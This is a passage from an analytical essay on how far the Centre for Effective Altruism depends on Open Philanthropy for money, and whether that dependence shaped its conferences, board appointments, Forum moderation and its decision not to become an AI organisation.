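Some replies disputed the 89%. The estimate leaves out $318 million given through GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, because many of GiveWell's donors are outside the movement. Including it would lower Open Philanthropy's share to about 63%, though this counts some money twice because Open Philanthropy also gives to GiveWell. One critic argued that many donors who care about effectiveness fund the same causes without considering themselves effective altruists. He said this did not apply to building the movement itself, which is CEA's job. By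 his rough figures, people using Giving What We Can's donation platform had given about $34 million in a year, of which only $2 million went to effective altruism or to promoting effective giving.

The arithmetic is sound for the movement as a whole, but an average does not determine the share at any one organisation. CEA's spending of about $20 million is under 3% of the total in the estimate, and other donors could have paid for half of it with about 12% of their $87 million. CEA could therefore have relied on Open Philanthropy less, but it is hard to see why those donors should have wanted to pay for it, since they would have had to take the money from causes they had already chosen, such as animal welfare, and give it to an organisation that Open Philanthropy was willing to fund anyway.

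### What CEA did about it

CEA made funding diversity one of its main aims for 2025 and 2026. Zach and Oscar warned that relying on a single funder posed a huge risk to the movement, and admitted that CEA had never learned to raise money because it could always turn to Open Philanthropy or FTX. Most of their plan was about raising money for the field, and it covered diversifying CEA's own income only briefly, in a list of internal improvements.

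One early project was to recruit donors at conferences. Giving What We Can signed up 203 people at 11 CEA events between April and December 2024, and estimated that they would give $9.8 million over their lifetimes to charities other than CEA.

The larger step was to merge with EA Funds, which collects donations and passes them on through four funds covering global development, animal welfare, the long-term future and the movement's own infrastructure. The two had been one project between 2017 and 2020. In *EA Funds and CEA are merging*, Caleb, Zach and Oscar promised that each fund would spend donations only on its own grants, not on CEA's operations. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA therefore handles far more money from other donors than it used to, but can't spend it on its own staff or conferences.

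The merger may even have made CEA more dependent on Open Philanthropy for its own costs. In 2023 Open Philanthropy covered the whole operations budget of EA Funds, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. Caleb and colleagues expected it to keep paying for those operations through its support for CEA. They wanted other donors to cover a growing share and reported some success, mainly with the Animal Welfare Fund, but gave no figures. They also acknowledged that the merger, though meant to broaden funding, could make it harder for projects that compete with CEA to get any.

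In early 2026 CEA planned to hire a director of partnerships and more fundraisers. A key part of their work would be raising money for the field through EA Funds. CEA distinguished this from raising money for its own operating costs, for which it set no public target.

New wealth from AI companies could change this. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects it to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). There is no public sign so far that any of this money has changed CEA's income.

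New donors would not automatically help CEA. West understood that Open Philanthropy's future share would depend on how much other money was available for building the field of catastrophic risk reduction. If Coefficient Giving still works this way, a wave of new donors to the field would lower its fair share of CEA's budget even if none of them gave to CEA. CEA would then have to persuade them to make up the difference, or cut its spending.

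## Did dependence on one funder shape what CEA did?

Open Philanthropy could have influenced CEA by giving it orders, by paying for some kinds of work and not others, or through people who had worked for both organisations. There is no public evidence that it gave orders. Two of CEA's leaders have written that Open Philanthropy's funding choices affected CEA's work, which is good evidence that they did. Many people had ties to both organisations, but it is much harder to tell what difference that made.

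### Did Open Philanthropy give CEA orders?

West wrote in 2023 that, to his knowledge, Open Philanthropy had never asked CEA to stop an activity because the activity was not focused enough on catastrophic risks. He was asking for donations, partly by arguing that they would make CEA more independent, so he had some reason to play up Open Philanthropy's influence, but he also had a reason not to embarrass CEA's main funder. His statement does not cover requests to start something, or conversations with earlier chief executives that he may not have heard about.

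Open Philanthropy's published criticism of CEA in 2017 is the closest thing to an instruction on the public record. Open Philanthropy said it would judge CEA's research by whether it was useful to link to when explaining the movement's main ideas, or taught Open Philanthropy something important. CEA quoted this standard and then planned an online guide that fits the first criterion well. But some of CEA's changes that year had begun earlier or answered complaints from other people, so the criticism can't explain them all, and some of it may simply have been good advice.

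### Work that Open Philanthropy would not pay for

Open Philanthropy had declined to fund some activities because they were not focused enough on catastrophic risks. West wrote that, in practice, CEA would not do such work unless someone else paid for it. He gave no examples or amounts, so Open Philanthropy may have refused a few small projects or a whole programme. He also found it hard to predict what Open Philanthropy would fund the next year, so he did not press the point with donors.

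In an August 2024 post about CEA's direction, Zach Robinson, who had become its chief executive that February, listed funders among the factors that shape which causes CEA favours. He wrote that he would probably feel it was wrong to spend the Capacity Building team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and that CEA had to show progress on the measures its funders cared about if it wanted more money from them. He concluded that CEA was "incentivized to care about" reducing existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future.

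Respecting a donor's wishes is ordinary honesty, and it limits only how CEA spends that donor's money. The need to show the funder results probably affects more of what CEA does. If Open Philanthropy judges a general conference by how many people it moves into work on catastrophic risks, CEA has a reason to design the whole conference for people likely to make that move.

Conferences on single causes are the best public example of selective funding. In 2023 CEA's events team was considering one on global health and, less seriously, one on farm animal welfare. It had never attracted much money from donors who put those causes first. In February 2024 it devoted the EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area to catastrophic risks. Robinson's list that August of CEA's recent events on particular causes included a summit on effective giving but no conference on global health or farm animal welfare.

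The first reason he gave for the Bay Area theme was "our funder's priorities". But CEA might have chosen the theme anyway, because the events team also wanted to try conferences on single causes, most of its members leaned towards catastrophic risks as a cause, and Bay Area conferences had long attracted people who worked on AI safety.

The theme seems to have made little difference to who came. In CEA's *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 Global Catastrophic Risks* (2024), about 90% of respondents thought they would more likely than not have attended without the theme, and about half put the chance at 90% or higher. But the survey covered only attendees, so it missed anyone the theme put off. CEA planned two ordinary EA Globals for later that year and dropped the theme for the Bay Area in 2025.

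Ordinary EA Globals also give catastrophic risks the most space. According to Robinson, a third of main-stage content in 2023 was not about any one cause. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risks (about 43% of all main-stage content), 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. CEA's staff may have preferred this balance themselves, since they chose existential risk more often than any other priority in an informal survey that year.

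One critic on the EA Forum argued that receiving 80% of its budget from a team focused on catastrophic risks gave CEA an obvious incentive to share that team's priorities. The critic compared CEA to a centre for medical studies that gets most of its money from a group interested only in cardiology. The centre hires cardiologists, steers students towards cardiology and devotes one of its general conferences to the subject. The critic saw nothing wrong with this unless the centre claimed to represent medicine as a whole.

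Another commenter thought the problem could reinforce itself. In this account, CEA and similar organisations emphasise catastrophic risks because that is where their money comes from, and members who prefer other causes change their minds or gradually leave. Donors to global health and animal welfare then see less reason to support the movement's organisations, which become more dependent on the original funder. Robinson worried about a similar loop at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people in leading roles. If attendees say in a survey that they favour work on existential risks, CEA may invite more people who do that work, and they will answer the next survey.

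CEA replied that it had also sought money from Open Philanthropy's global health side, which was less willing to pay for talent. This explains the imbalance but does not remove the incentive. Open Philanthropy's programme for building effective altruism from a global health perspective began in July 2022 with a first-year budget of $10 million. The reader who wanted that side to provide 35% of CEA's budget was in effect asking it for about $8.8 million in 2023, nearly as much as the programme's entire first-year budget. Open Philanthropy may have kept the programme small because it thought movement-building did less for global health than direct aid, which would be a reasonable judgement. Whatever the reason, how Open Philanthropy divided its money largely determined whose priorities CEA had to satisfy.

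The critics' case is weaker if it assumes that CEA would otherwise have been just as large and more balanced. The catastrophic risks money also pays for general conferences, local groups and the Forum, which people working on animal welfare or global health use. Without it, CEA would probably have been much smaller, and those people would have lost services that donors in their own fields had mostly not offered to fund. CEA expands other work when it can find the money. According to Zach and Oscar, it planned to enlarge its Animal Welfare Fund significantly in 2026 and was hiring for several new roles there.

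### People who worked for both

A funder has less need to give orders if its staff help govern the organisation it funds. The main overlaps between Open Philanthropy and CEA were as follows.

| Date | Overlap |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Nick Beckstead, a CEA trustee, investigated Open Philanthropy's first grant to CEA |
| 2019 | Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy joined the board of the UK charity |
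| 2019 | Open Philanthropy's chief executive advised on the search for CEA's executive director |
| April 2023 | Robinson, formerly Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, and Eli Rose of its movement-building team joined the US board |
| 2023 | Zabel sat on the three-person committee that recommended Robinson as CEA's chief executive |
| February 2024 | Robinson started at CEA, and Rose moved to the UK board |
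| February 2024 | Anna Weldon, Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, joined the US board |
| March 2024 | Zabel left the UK board |

Weldon later worked for CEA. When 80,000 Hours announced its new boards after leaving Effective Ventures, it described her as CEA's chief operating officer.

The strongest objection was to the appointments of April 2023, when EV US, the American charity, announced that Robinson and Rose would join Beckstead and Nicole Ross on its board. Michael Plant, a philosopher who founded the Happier Lives Institute, pointed out that Rose worked for Open Philanthropy and the other three used to. He called this a "conflict of interest nightmare". He thought CEA's job was to balance the interests of different parts of the movement, and he found it hard to see how it could do that if every trustee came from the largest donor.

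Another reader noted that many trustees of the two charities clearly favoured work for the long-run future, while none clearly favoured helping people and animals alive now. A third defended the speed of the appointments, arguing that the board was too small to handle a crisis, that some members would have to step back from certain decisions, and that a broader search could wait until the board had two more people.

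In a separate discussion about Zabel's seat on the UK board, one Forum user thought it reasonable for Open Philanthropy to have a representative there, given how much of the budget it provided. The user argued that it would want someone on the board to make it less likely that its money went to things it did not support. Another user replied that a trustee is supposed to do what is best for the charity. This user argued that a trustee who also works for the funder has to serve two organisations whose interests sometimes differ, and may favour one without realising it.

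The defence makes sense from Open Philanthropy's point of view, but it is more or less an admission that the seat was a means of influence, and it justifies only one seat, not a whole board. However, Plant counts former employees as well as current ones. Only Rose still worked at Open Philanthropy. Ross and Robinson no longer had grants to give, and Beckstead had gone on to run the FTX Future Fund, though all three may have shared Open Philanthropy's outlook.

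The Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) keeps a register of interests, asks trustees to disclose conflicts of interest at the start of every board meeting and for written resolutions, and trains new trustees. Much of this is fairly recent. The Charity Commission found that the charity had previously lacked a formal process for identifying conflicts.

The same accounts state that their jobs gave Rose and Zabel "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about the charity's projects. Open Philanthropy gave the charity £7.1 million in the year to June 2025 and £14.4 million the year before. The accounts do not say whether Rose stayed out of decisions about this money. They do say that another trustee, Patrick Gruban, took no part in decisions on the charity's grants to Effective Altruism Germany, which he used to co-direct. Any rule keeping Rose out of decisions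 on Open Philanthropy's grants would have to come from Open Philanthropy rather than the charity, so this difference is not evidence that Rose did anything wrong.

From March 2024 the UK board had a better mix than the US board of April 2023. Zabel left that month, and Gruban joined on 20 March, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees Effective Ventures Foundation*, which lists him alongside Rose and Lincoln Quirk. Gruban led the national group for the movement's third-largest community, according to *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*, so he brought some of the wider representation Plant had asked for. But his group received about £425,000 from the charity in the year to June 2025, so he too came from an organisation that relied on this network for money. CEA's three-person board can now make its own rules about ties to funders.

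Robinson's appointment probably mattered more than any single seat. The search committee considered hundreds of people and gave dozens of them work tests, which it marked without knowing their names. Robinson stayed out of the decision. But someone whose job gave her influence over CEA's grants helped choose its leader, and Robinson was a former senior colleague of hers. One commenter who thought highly of Robinson still believed the appointment made CEA's thinking less independent of Open Philanthropy, and worried that the board would find it harder to remove him if he turned out to be a bad fit.

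West's assurance is less informative about this kind of influence, because a funder may never need to ask anything of a chief executive or trustee who already largely agrees with it.

### Can the Forum host criticism of Open Philanthropy?

CEA runs the EA Forum, where people in the movement publish much of their criticism of Open Philanthropy. For this reason, West wanted the Forum to have a wider range of donors, and he found it uncomfortable to ask an organisation to be the main funder of a site that publishes criticism of it. He knew of no case in which a donor had pressed CEA to remove a critical post.

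Robinson wrote that CEA does not approve or reject posts according to the cause they favour, and the Forum's content supports him. Plant's objection and the cardiology comparison appeared there, as did a comment calling the search that led to Robinson's appointment a "bureaucratic charade".

This is decent evidence against open censorship, but CEA's staff also choose which posts to promote, and bias in those choices would be much harder to spot. Writers who hope for a grant from Open Philanthropy may also decide not to criticise it, and nobody can count the posts they didn't write. Finding other donors for the Forum would not help these writers much, because they are worried about their own funding.

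CEA could protect the people who run the Forum by reserving part of the money from its other established donors for the site. The Forum could then keep going even if it angered Open Philanthropy. This would be fairly cheap, since the Forum's 2025 budget was roughly a third of what West had expected from those donors in 2024. CEA as a whole would still have reason to avoid angering Open Philanthropy.

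### Why didn't CEA become an AI organisation?

In his August 2024 post, Robinson committed CEA to a "principles-first" approach. CEA would promote general ideas about doing good, such as caring about how many lives are at stake and helping people regardless of who they are, without making any one cause its main focus. The board and search committee had been open to other directions when they were looking for a chief executive. In its March 2025 strategy, CEA described the decision as a choice not to become an AI organisation, and it stood by that choice in 2026.

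CEA kept its general mission even though its main funder cared most about risks from new technologies such as AI, and CEA's new chief executive had come from that funder. This counts against the idea that CEA simply does what its funder prefers. Open Philanthropy does not seem to have punished CEA for this. Between October 2024 and April 2025, after the post, it more than doubled the listed amount of its latest general support grant to CEA, which a funder that disliked CEA's direction would be unlikely to do.

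But Open Philanthropy may have wanted CEA to stay general. Its 2020 survey had suggested that broad conferences and local groups helped people into the careers it cared about. Robinson described a similar path, saying that a friend had spent years failing to interest him in AI safety. He then joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted to do as much good as he could, and came to take AI safety very seriously after many hours of talking with people in the movement. If his experience is typical, a general movement is a good way to recruit people to work on AI, and a funder focused on catastrophic risks has good reason to support one.

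Open Philanthropy's staff also had some input. Robinson thanked Rose, James Snowden and Lewis Bollard for helping to refine the post and its ideas. Snowden and Bollard worked on Open Philanthropy's global health and farm animal welfare programmes, so the advice did not come only from the team that pays for most of CEA. Asking for comments is normal, but it means CEA did not make the decision entirely independently of its funder.

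The commitment also leaves CEA free to favour some causes. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting more attention than any other. He rejected the idea that CEA should copy the movement's overall priorities, partly because some members had thought about them much more than others, and wrote that he saw the community as CEA's "team, not its customers". One reader objected that CEA's funding might be so narrow that it had to focus on pleasing its main donor to survive. Another argued that CEA owed more to the movement than to its donors, because a basic leadership organisation would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars a year, which members could easily raise. That sum may be enough for a small coordinating office, but it would not pay for even one EA Global.

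The decision would be stronger evidence of independence if Open Philanthropy had opposed it. Their known disagreements about which causes to support were over projects Open Philanthropy declined to fund, and CEA generally did not go ahead with those without other money. Robinson said he would like CEA to run more events on animal welfare and global health and to have funding that better matched its general mission. He expected the obstacles to be donors' differing willingness to pay, a shortage of staff time and, in some cases, a lack of interest among CEA's own staff. New donors could pay for more staff, but they would not necessarily change what the staff wanted to work on.
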